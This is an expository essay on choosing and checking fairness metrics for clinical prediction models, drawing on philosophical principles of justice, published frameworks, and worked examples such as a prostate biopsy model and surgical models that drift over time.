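Suppose one model has an AUROC of 0.90 for men, 0.80 for women and 0.85 overall. D is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, so the equity-scaled AUROC is 0.85 / 1.10 = 0.77. A second model has an AUROC of 0.78 for men, for women and overall. Its D is zero, so its equity-scaled AUROC is also 0.78. The second model scores higher, although it ranks patients less accurately within each group.

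A woman with glaucoma would have no reason to want the second model. The formula also sets how much accuracy is worth giving up to close a gap, and Matos and colleagues found no clear motivation for this metric or several similar ones. The formula does give accuracy some weight, since a model no better than a coin toss scores only 0.5, even if it performs equally well for every group.

### Five principles and three models

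Political philosophers have proposed several principles for sharing benefits, and these can favor different models. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, for example, Binns (2017) asks whether fairness means giving everyone an equal chance of a benefit or minimizing harm to the least advantaged.

Suppose a disease affects 100 people in each of two equally large groups, and doctors currently find 70 of them in group A and 30 in group B. A hospital can buy one of three models, which all produce the same number of false alarms in each group.

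| | Ill people found in group A | Ill people found in group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Model X | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Model Y | 80 | 66 | 146 |
| Model Z | 62 | 62 | 124 |

A hospital that only wanted to find as many ill people as possible would buy model X. The next table matches five other principles with metrics.

| Principle | Matching metric | Model with the best score |
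|---|---|---|
| Strict equality: no group should do worse than another | Parity, meaning no gap in a chosen rate | Z |
| Equality of opportunity: people with the same claim should have the same chance | Equal sensitivity | Z |
| Priority to the worst off | Sensitivity in the worst-served group | Y |
| Enough for everyone | A floor, such as 65% sensitivity in every group | Y, the only one that passes |
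| Health equity: health services should narrow unjust gaps in health | The remaining gap in outcomes, here ill people found | Z, or Y if no group may end up worse off than it is now |

### Strict equality and leveling down

Model Z has no gap, but it finds fewer ill people in group A than doctors find without any model, and fewer in group B than model Y does. A hospital that judged models only by their gaps would still buy it. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of problem the leveling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then in a world where some people are blind, blinding everyone else would in one way be an improvement, which most people find absurd.

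Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that the field has adopted "strict egalitarianism by default". Most researchers define fairness as reducing the gaps between groups while preserving as much of the original accuracy as possible. This definition treats harming the better-off group as equal to helping the worse-off group if both close the gap. In their cancer screening example, a hospital that closes the gap by making detection worse for one group, known as levelling down, will miss cancers it could have found.

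Egalitarians usually reply that equality is one value among several. On this view, leveling down makes things better in one respect but worse overall, so egalitarians don't have to recommend it. This reply defends the principle but not a metric that reports only the gap, because a hospital would also have to know what each group gained or lost.

Leveling down is easier to defend when one group's advantage is another group's loss. If a model overestimates how urgently one group needs kidney transplants, lowering that group's scores moves other patients up the list. But in diagnosis, missing a tumor in one patient does not help anyone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that leveling down can sometimes be justified, but they found that researchers on fair machine learning do not do the measurement, reporting and analysis needed to justify it. The developer of model Z would have to report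 that it misses 28 more ill people in group A than model X does, and that group B gains two diagnoses.

### Equal chances for people who are ill

Equality of opportunity is easier to defend in medicine than strict equality. An ill person needs a diagnosis whatever their race or sex, so it seems unfair if ill people in one group are less likely to get one. This appears to lead directly to a requirement of equal sensitivity across groups.

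It follows only if a patient's claim depends on actually being ill, which nobody knows when the prediction is made. If the claim depends on the patient's risk, as far as a doctor can tell, the same principle requires doctors to treat patients with equal risks alike, which takes calibrated estimates and one threshold. The two readings conflict when groups have different mixes of risk, as in the earlier statin example.

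The case for equal sensitivity is strongest when medicine knows less about one group. Suppose a model of heart attacks relies on symptoms that researchers described mainly in men. It will assign a low risk to many women who are having heart attacks, and those estimates may be well calibrated, because most women with the same recorded symptoms are not having one. A woman who is having a heart attack can still object that she was less likely to be diagnosed than an equally ill man because researchers had studied fewer people like her. Her objection is about missing information, so the right response is to collect better data or use a better test, and making the model miss more men would not help her.

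Matos and colleagues regard equal opportunity as well grounded, but they think researchers should report it together with the comparison of false-positive rates. They advise against equalized odds, which merges the two comparisons into one number that is harder to interpret. They ground equal opportunity in a principle, but a clinic still has to show that the principle and the metric fit its own decision.

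### The worst-off group or a floor for everyone

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people who did not know their place in society would want its worst-off members to do as well as possible. The matching metric is the model's performance in the group it serves worst. Model Y is best by this metric because it finds 66 ill people in group B, more than any other model.

The metric puts no limit on what other people lose. It also ranks model Z above model X because the worst-served group gets 62 diagnoses instead of 60, although model Z finds 26 fewer ill people overall. Some philosophers therefore give extra weight to the worst off without giving them absolute priority. A hospital that did this could prefer model Y to model X and still reject model Z, but it would have to say how much extra weight it used.

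It is also doubtful whether Rawls's principle applies to a single model. He was writing about a society's basic institutions, and by the worst off he meant people with the poorest prospects in life. The group that a model serves worst may be quite well off. It may also be the smallest group and score low only by chance. Matos and colleagues recommend using worst-group sensitivity with caution. To avoid prioritizing a well-off group, a hospital could apply the metric only to groups that already have worse health or less access to care.

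Another view is that justice requires everyone to have enough, and that inequality above that level is acceptable. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, such as a rule that a model must reach a stated sensitivity in every group. A developer can meet this rule only by raising sensitivity in the groups that fall short, because lowering it in a better-served group doesn't help. But if the developer does this simply by lowering a group's threshold, healthy members of that group will undergo more unnecessary tests.

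Which models pass depends on where the floor is set. At 60% sensitivity all three models pass, at 65% only model Y does, and at 70% none do. A floor also allows large gaps between groups above it. Matos and colleagues favor a minimum acceptable performance for all groups over parity whatever the consequences, but they warn that a group that benefits less from a model may be the first to lose out when the model's performance declines over time.

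A less arbitrary candidate for the floor is the care that patients would get without the model. Models X and Y improve on current care in both groups, but model Z does not in group A. However, current care finds only 30 of the 100 ill people in group B, and if neglect caused that low figure, using it as group B's floor would mean accepting the neglect. The hospital could instead require the model to find 70% of ill people in both groups, the level its doctors already reach in group A. It should then keep looking for a better model, and might use model X or Y in the meantime because either is better than using no model.

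### Narrowing gaps in health

Health equity is the principle that avoidable differences in health between groups are unjust and that health services should reduce them. Under this principle, a model that works better for a disadvantaged group than for everyone else can be good, even though it violates parity.

In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) defend models of this kind, which they call affirmative algorithms. Their example is knee pain. Doctors grade arthritis on X-rays with a scale developed in the 1960s in a White British population, and the scale explains little of the extra pain that Black and poorer patients in the US report. An algorithm trained on X-rays and pain reports from a more diverse group of patients explained much more of that extra pain.

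Grote and Keeling suppose that a clinician judges pain correctly for 90% of White patients and 70% of Black patients, and that an algorithm has the reverse figures. If the clinician, when unsure, defers to the algorithm's confident predictions, their joint decisions could be about 90% accurate for both groups, even though the algorithm alone fails a parity test. Grote and Keeling conclude that patients have a complaint about fairness only when the final decision is unfair. An algorithm that passes a parity test can also lead to unfair decisions if doctors respond differently to the same score in different patients.

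The figures are invented, and the 90% result depends on both the clinician and the algorithm being confident only when they are right. Grote and Keeling reject the simplest way to get the same result, letting the algorithm diagnose Black patients and the clinician diagnose White patients, because it could be degrading to Black patients and leave the clinician's biases unaddressed. They also point out that the algorithm's benefit depends on why the pain differs. If stress or physically demanding work causes the extra pain, more knee surgery could do more harm than good.

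HEAL (health equity assessment of machine learning performance), a metric built on the same principle, measures whether a model performs better in groups with a greater burden of disease. Suppose three groups have burdens that fall in even steps from the first to the third. A model with sensitivities of 62%, 61% and 60% in these groups has a perfect correlation between burden and performance, while one with sensitivities of 93%, 94% and 95% has the worst possible correlation. Yet the second model would find at least 50% more ill people in every group, including the group in greatest need, so this correlation alone does not track health equity.

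A hospital could avoid this mistake by using HEAL only to choose between models that already work well for everyone. Matos and colleagues also object to the version based on sensitivity because the choice of outside data on disease burden can be arbitrary. For instance, a group may have a heavy burden of skin disease because of a condition the model does not detect. They consider subgroup net benefit more promising, and it comes closer to the principle, although it too can reward leveling down.

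### Whether fairness requires equal error rates

Some philosophers think no argument could show that fairness requires equal error rates, because a perfectly fair procedure can produce unequal ones. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people who are each given a coin at random and then randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the label, reports that chance as the person's risk, and predicts heads if it is above 50%.

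| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labeled 75%, 8 labeled 12.5% | 10 labeled 60%, 10 labeled 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm uses the only relevant fact and ignores the rooms, so nobody can complain that it treated them unfairly because of their room. Yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, even though the base rates are equal. Its mistakes are more common in room B because the coins there have a chance of heads closer to 50%. It satisfies only calibration within groups, and Hedden concludes that none of the other criteria is necessary for fairness.

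One objection is that race and sex, unlike the rooms in Hedden's coin example, affect people's health, their care and what doctors write in their records. Hedden accepts this, but replies that a single case of a fair algorithm violating a criterion shows that the criterion is not necessary for fairness. A response summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that the coin argument does not apply to most machine learning systems in use. Hedden also grants that real groups with equal base rates probably have similar distributions of risk. A hospital therefore has good reason to look for a fault if two groups of patients are equally likely to have a disease and a model finds 90% of cases in one and 60% in the other.

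Long (2020) makes a similar case against equal false-positive rates in *Fairness in machine learning*, using an example about grades. A teacher has two sections of 30 students. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In both sections, 80% of the B's the teacher gives are correct.

In section 1, the teacher gives 10 Bs, two of them wrongly, and 10% of the students who deserved an A get a B. In section 2, the teacher gives 20 Bs, four of them wrongly, and 40% of such students do. The teacher applies the same rubric to every paper, so a student in section 2 who wrongly got a B would have received the same grade in section 1. That student can complain about the wrong grade, but not about unfairness to section 2, even though the error rate there is four times as high.

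For Long, fairness depends on the decision threshold, which should give proper weight to the interests of everyone an error might harm. If an error is equally bad for people in each group, one threshold is fair, provided the scores are calibrated. Otherwise the threshold will mean different things for different groups. If an error is worse for people in one group, that group should have its own threshold. A difference in base rates alone never justifies a separate threshold. This fits medical practice well, since doctors already set thresholds by weighing benefit and harm.

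Calibration isn't sufficient on Long's account either, because patients could object that a calibrated model was needlessly inaccurate, or that someone chose it to put them at a disadvantage. Loi and Heitz doubt that calibration is always necessary. They argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) that violating it is unfair only in some cases, so a persuasive example from one setting does not establish a general rule.

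*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) defends a limited role for error rates. Equal predictive accuracy concerns what a decision maker should believe about a person, but fairness usually concerns how to act. Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. If this ratio is very different for one group, the decision maker may care less about one kind of mistake when that group suffers it. Hellman treats an unequal ratio as an important reason to suspect unfairness, though not as unfair in itself.

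In the statin example, the clinic gave 250 unnecessary treatments and missed 14 cases in group A, a ratio of about 18 to 1. In group B it gave 480 and missed eight, a ratio of 60 to 1. Someone who saw only these ratios might suspect that the clinic was careless about overtreating group B. On checking, they would find that it applied the same medically sound threshold to everyone. Hedden, too, allows that violating a criterion can be some evidence of unfairness.

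### Proposals from medical ethics

Medical ethicists have raised the more practical worry that doctors will trust a model because its developers have called it fair. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues wrote in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2020 that treating fairness as a purely technical problem is ethically problematic. Biological and social causes of illness are hard to separate, so a developer who forces a model to be neutral between groups may remove differences that matter for care. They thought this could harm the vulnerable patients the developer meant to protect.

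Their criticism is strongest against metrics that developers enforce during training, and the experiments on equalized odds described earlier support it. It doesn't explain how a hospital should choose between conflicting values. JustEFAB, a guideline that McCradden and other colleagues published in 2023, offers more help with this choice. Under the guideline, developers should choose between values explicitly, as a design decision, with reference to medical ethics and social justice. It covers the model from design through a silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients without influencing their care, to evaluation in practice. People who follow the guideline have to give reasons for their choices, but two hospitals could follow it carefully and reach different answers.

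*What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) develops a framework using a real model that gives intensive-care doctors up to 12 hours' warning of circulatory failure. Its developers trained the model on records from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland, where 65% of the patients were male. Hoche and colleagues ask developers to choose a metric that suits the clinical task, decide which gaps matter, and state an ethical goal for reducing them. The goal can be egalitarian (make the gap smaller) or maximin (do the best for the worst-served group).

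They chose sensitivity because missing a circulatory failure can kill a patient and a false alarm probably will not. They then treated three gaps differently:

- The model would miss 23 more failures in 1,000 men than in 1,000 women with the same number of failures. The gap was statistically significant, but they judged it small enough to accept.
- Sensitivity was lower for patients under 65. They accepted this too, because younger patients face less risk of serious harm from the model's mistakes.
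- Sensitivity was only 48% for neurological patients. They decided to correct this.

The neurological gap came from the outcome label. The model counted low blood pressure as a sign of circulatory failure, but doctors often use drugs to keep neurological patients' blood pressure higher than usual, so the ordinary cutoff was wrong for them. After the developers raised the cutoff by 10 mmHg, sensitivity rose to 63%. Recalibrating the scores for each group and training separate models had not helped.

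Whether the correction made the model fairer depends on the stated goal. It helped the worst-served group, as maximin requires, and cut the gap between neurological patients and the rest from 35 to 19 points. But it slightly increased the spread across all the clinical groups, because performance fell a little for respiratory patients. Hoche and colleagues count reducing the spread as another form of egalitarianism, and by that standard the change was slightly harmful, though few doctors would object to it. Part of the improvement may also come from counting different events, since the new cutoff changed what counts as circulatory failure.

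The framework's one limit on every trade-off is that reducing a gap should not push the model below the standard of care. If a developer cannot meet that limit, doctors should use the model only for the patients it serves well, or not at all. Hoche and colleagues deliberately give no numerical cutoff for an acceptable gap, so their judgment that the difference between men and women was small is open to dispute. They also had no data on ethnicity or income, so they could not check for gaps between those groups.

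Their list of metrics defines equalized odds as equal AUROC, a mistake that a statistician would catch. Two groups can have the same AUROC but very different sensitivities and false-positive rates at the threshold doctors use. Trespassing can happen in either direction, since a team with expertise in ethics can still make errors about the metrics.

### Metrics as alarms

Much of this criticism no longer applies if a metric is used only as a warning. A gap in sensitivity then prompts an investigation, and closing the gap is not itself the goal. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend using parity measures this way, not as targets for selecting a model. For the neurological patients, a gap led the researchers to discover a faulty definition of circulatory failure, and fixing the definition helped the patients.

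A hospital needs less justification to treat a gap in sensitivity between groups as a warning sign than to make equal sensitivity a goal. For the goal, it has to show that patients are better served when the gap is smaller, but for a warning sign it only has to show that gaps are more common when something has gone wrong. Hedden's coin example doesn't refute that link, because it shows only that a fair predictor can also produce a gap.

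This defense fails once a developer optimizes for the metric. *Goodhart's law* holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) describes how computer scientists typically build fairness into a model by maximizing performance subject to a numerical constraint, such as a maximum gap in accuracy. If the developers of the intensive-care model had equalized sensitivity by lowering the threshold for neurological patients, the gap would have disappeared, but the faulty definition might have remained.

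A fairness metric used as an alarm can also miss a fault. The algorithm that selected patients by cost overlooked sicker Black patients, and neither demographic parity nor calibration against cost would have revealed this. A hospital that relies on such metrics therefore needs to know which faults each one can detect, and it can't learn that from the ethical principle behind the metric.

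## How a clinical team can check a metric

Hospitals can choose among dozens of fairness metrics, and a badly chosen one can reassure doctors about a model that fails some of their patients. Matos and colleagues drew a decision diagram to narrow the choice. A team works through three questions:

1. Are the patterns in the recorded data acceptable as a standard? If the team trusts the outcome label, it can use a performance-dependent metric, which compares how well the model predicts that label in each group. If the label may contain an injustice that the model should not repeat, such as unequal access to care, the team should use a performance-independent metric, which compares only the predictions.
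2. Does the team care about the predicted risks or about the yes-or-no flags? Predicted risks call for a probability-based metric and flags for a threshold-dependent one.
3. Which aspect of performance matters? This question applies only to teams that trust their label. For predicted risks, they can compare calibration, ranking or overall accuracy. For flags, they can compare one or two rates from the confusion table, a summary of the whole table, or clinical utility.

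For example, a team would choose calibration if it trusts its diagnoses, shows doctors a percentage, and wants 10% to mean the same thing for men and women.

Matos and colleagues also rated the metrics at three levels of guidance. The table gives the main examples.

| Level | Metric | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended if | AUROC parity (equal AUROCs) | The team also compares calibration |
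| Recommended if | Subgroup net benefit | There is a clear clinical reason to measure utility |
| Recommended if | Conditional demographic parity | The legitimate factor, such as another illness, should not affect the groups differently |
| Use with caution | Demographic parity, disparate impact | Useful only if the groups have the same risk, the share flagged matters and the threshold is appropriate |
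| Use with caution | Calibration metrics | Need a calibration plot for each group and a comparison of ranking |
| Use with caution | Equal opportunity | Needs a comparison of false-positive rates beside it |
| Use with caution | Worst-group sensitivity | One small group with a poor result can decide the score |
| Inadvisable | Equalized odds | Merges two rates into a number that is hard to interpret |
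| Inadvisable | Overall accuracy gap | Treats every error alike |
| Inadvisable | Equity-scaled AUROC | Lacks validation |

The expert reviewers give calibration metrics only the middle rating, although their top rating for AUROC parity depends on comparing calibration. They object to vague definitions and to scores that don't show whether a model's estimates are too high or too low. A plot for each group would show this.

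The diagram is most useful to a team that already understands its model. The diagram's first question could have led a hospital that distrusted cost as a measure of illness to choose demographic parity, which would have missed the bias against Black patients. The team needs to know more about the decision, the patients and the data before it chooses a metric.

### Eight steps

A team can take the steps in this order, since an early answer often makes a later calculation unnecessary.

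| Step | Question | Evidence needed | Answer that rules a metric out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision | What does a flag do for the patient? | What happens to flagged and unflagged patients | The metric treats a flag as a benefit, but patients need an accurate answer |
| 2. Groups | Whom might the model serve badly, and why? | Interviews with clinicians and patients; known weaknesses of the inputs | The team cannot calculate the metric for the group at risk |
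| 3. Label | Do the records capture the outcome equally well in every group? | Chart reviews, surveys or a second measure of the outcome | The metric relies on a label that misses more illness in one group |
| 4. Risk | Should the groups differ in risk? | Disease registries, surveys and clinical knowledge | The metric demands equal flags or error rates although risks differ |
| 5. Threshold | Why do doctors act at this risk? | The benefit and harm of acting | The metric depends on a threshold that nobody can justify clinically |
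| 6. Principle | What does the clinic owe these patients? | A written reason, and a search for cases where the score improves and patients lose | The score can improve while every group does worse |
| 7. Sample | Could these data show a gap that matters? | The number of ill patients in the smallest group, and a confidence interval | The interval contains both a harmless gap and a serious one |
| 8. Response | What would the team do about a gap? | A plan, agreed before anyone calculates the metric | Every possible result would lead to the same action |

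### What a flag does, and to whom

Which error is worse can depend on how a clinic uses a model, even if the model stays the same. Banja, Gichoya and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness as an afterthought*, imagine a clinic with a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. If managers double-book those slots, a patient whom the model wrongly flags may wait longer and get a shorter visit, so the clinic should compare false-positive rates across patient groups. If staff instead phone flagged patients to offer help getting there, the worse error is missing someone who needed the call, so the clinic should compare sensitivity.

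Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, match metrics to three hospital decisions by similar reasoning. For a sepsis alarm, they compare the share of missed cases at a fixed alarm rate, because each hour's delay in treating septic shock lowers survival by about 7.6%. For a predicted risk of death in intensive care, they choose calibration, because doctors use the number itself when they discuss the goals of treatment with families. For a readmission score used to give patients extra support at home, they choose the share of missed cases, because they argue that a false alarm only wastes resources. This argument is weak where home-care nurses are scarce, since visiting a patient who does not need it may leave another patient without a visit.

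Researchers usually define patient groups by what the dataset records. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health-care AI. Of these, 90% defined groups by demographic characteristics, most often sex (67%) and race or ethnicity (64%). Only 19% used socioeconomic factors, such as insurance, and 14% used clinical ones, such as another disease. None compared patients by disability or by how well they spoke English.

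Mahamadou and colleagues then examined three tools that Stanford Health Care was considering. They interviewed 28 patients, clinicians and developers, who named 11 groups that the tools might harm. Few of these groups would appear in a standard comparison:

- One tool identifies blood tests that doctors could skip because the result will probably not change. A clinician worried about patients restarting anticoagulants after a bleed, whose blood counts can look stable and still need watching.
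- Another looks for a rare thickening of the heart muscle in electrocardiograms. A developer warned that a pattern suggesting this disease in other people can be normal in young Black athletes.
- The third predicts which patients will return to the hospital within 30 days. A patient pointed out that people who read little English may struggle with their medication after they go home.

The interviews came from one institution and mostly recorded worries rather than measured failures. But they needed few resources and identified how a model could fail, which a gap between two demographic groups does not show.

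A team can also search the data for groups nobody thought of. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) proposes an algorithm that finds the patient characteristic along which predicted and observed outcomes diverge most. If the divergence is larger than chance would explain, the algorithm splits the patients by that characteristic and repeats the search within each group. In six models of death after a heart attack, it repeatedly found differences in performance by age, sex, blood pressure and severity of heart failure. It can use only recorded characteristics, so at a hospital that does not record language, it would miss patients who read little English.

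Testing more groups raises the chance of a false alarm. A team that tests 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm even if the model performs equally well for all of them. Neher and Wolfson's algorithm corrects for this, but someone who runs 20 separate comparisons by hand has to make the correction themselves.

### The label, the expected risk and the threshold

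A team that already uses a model has another problem with its label, because the model may have changed the outcomes. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 20% risk of a complication, and the model estimates this correctly. Doctors respond by treating half of them, which halves those patients' risk. Only 150 complications occur instead of 200, so the model seems to overestimate risk by a third. If doctors treat men more often than women, the model will also seem worse calibrated for men.

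Neher and Wolfson estimate what would have happened without treatment. They combine a model of who receives treatment with a model of how untreated patients fare, and the estimate is valid if either model is correct. The method requires records of the facts that influenced doctors' treatment decisions. A hospital without these records can more safely check the metric on data from before the AI model was introduced.

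For the fourth step, the team should use data from outside the hospital, such as a disease registry, because a hospital that underdiagnoses a group will also underestimate that group's risk. If the groups differ in risk, equal shares and equal error rates are poor goals, as the two-group example showed.

The threshold also needs a clinical reason, because statistical software can compute a threshold without one. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) studied models that predict complications after surgery in US veterans' hospitals. For research purposes, it used the thresholds that maximized the average of sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate). The threshold for pneumonia was 3.7%. A doctor who adopted it would accept up to 26 false alarms for each correct one, which may be reasonable for breathing exercises but not for antibiotics. If nobody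 can defend a threshold, the team should compare calibration and AUROC, or repeat the comparison across the range of thresholds that doctors would consider.

### The principle, the sample and the response

The same surgical models show why a team should look for cases in which a metric improves while patients do worse. In the initial test data, the pneumonia model was 9 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, so it favored women by that measure. However, its sensitivity was 18 points lower for women, so it missed a larger share of their pneumonias. Accuracy was higher for women because they had pneumonia less often and the model raised fewer false alarms about them. A clinic that wants to avoid missing ill women therefore cannot rely on accuracy.

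The size of the smallest group limits how precisely a team can measure a metric. Suppose a model flags 32 of the 40 ill patients in one group. Its sensitivity there is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 90%. The model could plausibly be missing a third of the group's ill patients, or only an eighth. If it flagged 320 of 400, the interval would be about 76% to 84%.

Before collecting data, a team can estimate how many ill patients it needs in each group. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two sensitivities p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, the usual approximation is

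n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the model's sensitivity is 80% in the better-served group, this gives:

| Sensitivity in the other group | Ill patients needed in each group | All patients needed in each group, if 5% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 1,600 |
| 70% | 290 | 5,800 |
| 75% | 1,090 | 22,000 |

Many hospitals will not have 5,800 patients in a minority group, so a 10-point gap can go undetected there for years. Matos and colleagues found that researchers rarely report confidence intervals for fairness metrics and have largely ignored sample size.

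Roy and colleagues showed the danger with simulated patients. They compared error rates between age groups for 16 diseases and found an average gap of 11 points, which was not statistically significant for any disease. But the smallest age group had only about 30 patients with the disease, too few to reliably detect a gap below 33 points, so a report of "no significant difference" would have been weak evidence of equal error rates. The largest gaps, averaging 70 points, were between combinations of race and insurance. The smallest of these groups had about three patients with the disease, so chance could account for much of the gap.

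A team with too few patients from a group can pool several years of records or share results with other hospitals. Until it can, it should report that it does not know whether the model is fair to that group.

The last step keeps a team from calculating a gap and then explaining it away. Chakradeo and colleagues describe a problem that Danish doctors already know about. Since 1997, doctors in Denmark have judged fetal size against Scandinavian growth curves. Babies of Southeast Asian women tend to be smaller, so doctors may classify a healthy one as too small and order extra scans. They accept this error because the scans may prevent deaths. The opposite error is harder to defend, because a baby that is large for a Southeast Asian mother can look normal on the Scandinavian curve. Its mother may then miss a referral for diabetes testing, although her group has a higher risk of diabetes in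 pregnancy. Measuring this gap again would not help unless someone was prepared to change the curve or the referral rule.

### A prostate biopsy model

A team could apply the eight steps to the prostate biopsy case that Matos and colleagues describe. Doctors may refer men for a biopsy if a blood test shows a PSA (prostate-specific antigen) level of 3 ng/mL or higher, but only a small proportion of these men have high-grade cancer. A model can spare some of the others a biopsy. Suppose a US hospital tests such a model on 1,000 men who have had biopsies. The hospital's numbers are invented.

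| | Black men | Other men |
|---|---|---|
| Men who had a biopsy | 200 | 800 |
| High-grade cancer found | 40 (20%) | 120 (15%) |
| Cancers the model predicted before the biopsies | 28 (14%) | 118 (15%) |
| Men with high-grade cancer whom the model flagged | 32 (80%) | 102 (85%) |
| Other men whom the model flagged | 80 (50%) | 240 (35%) |

A flag leads to a biopsy, which can cause pain and infection and helps only men who have a dangerous cancer. Each man is best off with an accurate estimate of his risk, so biopsying the same share of each group would not benefit either group.

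Comparing groups by race is reasonable because prostate cancer is more common among Black men in the US. A urologist would probably also compare men who do and don't take finasteride, a drug for an enlarged prostate that roughly halves PSA and could make the risk of men who take it look too low.

**Label.** Only men who had a biopsy have results, so the 80% in the table is the model's sensitivity among those men, not among all men with cancer. The team should find out whether Black men with a high PSA are less likely to get a biopsy. Matos and colleagues also suggest checking conditional demographic parity, and the team can include every man with a high PSA in this check, biopsied or not. If the model flags Black men less often than other men of the same age and PSA, the team should ask why.

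The groups probably differ in risk, so neither demographic parity nor equal error rates is a suitable goal. The higher false-positive rate for Black men does not by itself show that the model is unfair to them.

**Threshold.** If the urologists and patients agree that finding one high-grade cancer justifies up to nine unnecessary biopsies, the threshold is 10%. Without such an agreement, the team could not interpret the flags in the table.

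The hospital adopts the principles that men with equal risks should get the same advice and that no group should do worse than it would if every man with a high PSA had a biopsy. Calibration in each group matches the first principle, and net benefit matches the second.

Among the other men, the model misses 18 cancers and spares 440 men an unnecessary biopsy. If each missed cancer counts as nine unnecessary biopsies, the 18 count as 162, so the model is clearly useful. Among Black men, it misses eight cancers and spares 80 men an unnecessary biopsy. The eight cancers count as 72 unnecessary biopsies, so the model is only slightly better than giving everyone a biopsy.

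**Sample.** The 5-point gap in sensitivity is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 19 points in favor of the other men to 9 points in favor of Black men. The net benefit for Black men is also uncertain, since one more missed cancer would make the model worse for them than using no model. The evidence on calibration is a little stronger. The model predicted cancer in 14% of Black men, but 20% had it, with an interval from 15% to 26%, so the model probably underestimates their risk.

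The team could raise the prostate cancer risk estimates for Black men, which would put more of them above the 10% threshold for biopsy. It should first look for a missing risk factor, such as how quickly a man's PSA is rising, because adding it might improve the estimates for everyone. Meanwhile, it could warn doctors that a Black man with an estimate just below 10% may well have a true risk above it.

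### What hospitals do now

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analyzed a national survey in which 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of these, 57% reported evaluating all or most of their models for bias, and another 17% reported evaluating some or a few. In 2023, the shares were 44% and 29%. The total share that checked for bias hardly changed, but the hospitals that did were covering more of their models.

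A University of Minnesota research brief on the 2023 survey puts the share of hospitals that evaluated models for bias much lower, at 44%. That figure apparently counts only hospitals that checked all or most of their models. The brief reports that hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to evaluate models.

Chang and colleagues do not report which metrics hospitals used, which groups they compared or what they did about the results. A hospital could have answered yes after comparing accuracy between men and women once. Another 21% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had checked for bias, although the survey went to the person who knew most about its information technology. Only about half of the hospitals surveyed responded. The survey shows that hospitals consider bias worth checking, but it does not measure how well they check it.

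Banja and colleagues quote a report that some developers use fairness tools "as a last box to check" before releasing a product. By then, correcting a biased label may require rebuilding the model, whereas adjusting a threshold can close the measured gap in an afternoon. In 2024, 80% of the hospitals using predictive AI had models from the supplier of their record system, so many clinical teams can't influence a model's design. They can still ask the supplier what the label records and compare predictions with outcomes in their own patients.

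### Why one check is not enough

A good result at the hospital where developers built a model may not hold elsewhere. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The models looked for three conditions, or for no abnormality. The researchers measured how much more often each model missed illness in one group than in another, comparing patients by age, race, sex, and race and sex together. They then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals, including some in Spain and Vietnam.

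Models that ranked patients accurately in Boston usually did so elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of task and patient characteristic, models with smaller gaps between patient groups in Boston tended to have larger gaps at the other hospitals. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak. For fluid around the lungs, however, the gap between age groups in Boston predicted the gap elsewhere almost perfectly.

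One likely reason is that models can use signs of a patient's age or race in the X-ray as a shortcut to the diagnosis, and that shortcut may work differently at a hospital with different patients. The models that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals. A hospital that buys a model can't easily test for this, but it can repeat the fairness check on its own X-rays before doctors rely on the result.

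Fairness can also change over time at the same hospitals, which researchers call fairness drift. Davis and colleagues trained surgical models on cases from 2013 and followed them until 2023, covering about 1.7 million operations. The models predicted death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. The researchers compared Black with White patients and women with men every three months, and found that the gaps changed over the years.

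The researchers updated a model by recalibrating it whenever its estimates for the whole population became less accurate. This sometimes restored fairness and sometimes widened a gap, even when the gap had been stable. Over 90% of the patients were men, so a correction based on the whole population mostly reflects errors in men's estimates. If a model begins to overestimate men's risk but stays accurate for women, lowering everyone's estimates will make it underestimate women's risk. Teams should therefore repeat the check after every update as well as at regular intervals.

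Frequent checks need many patients. Women had about 3,700 operations per quarter across the entire veterans' system, and fewer than 40 of the women died within 30 days, so a single hospital could not detect a change in sensitivity for women's deaths from one quarter to the next. It could track calibration for more common outcomes, such as readmission, and pool results with other hospitals for rare ones.

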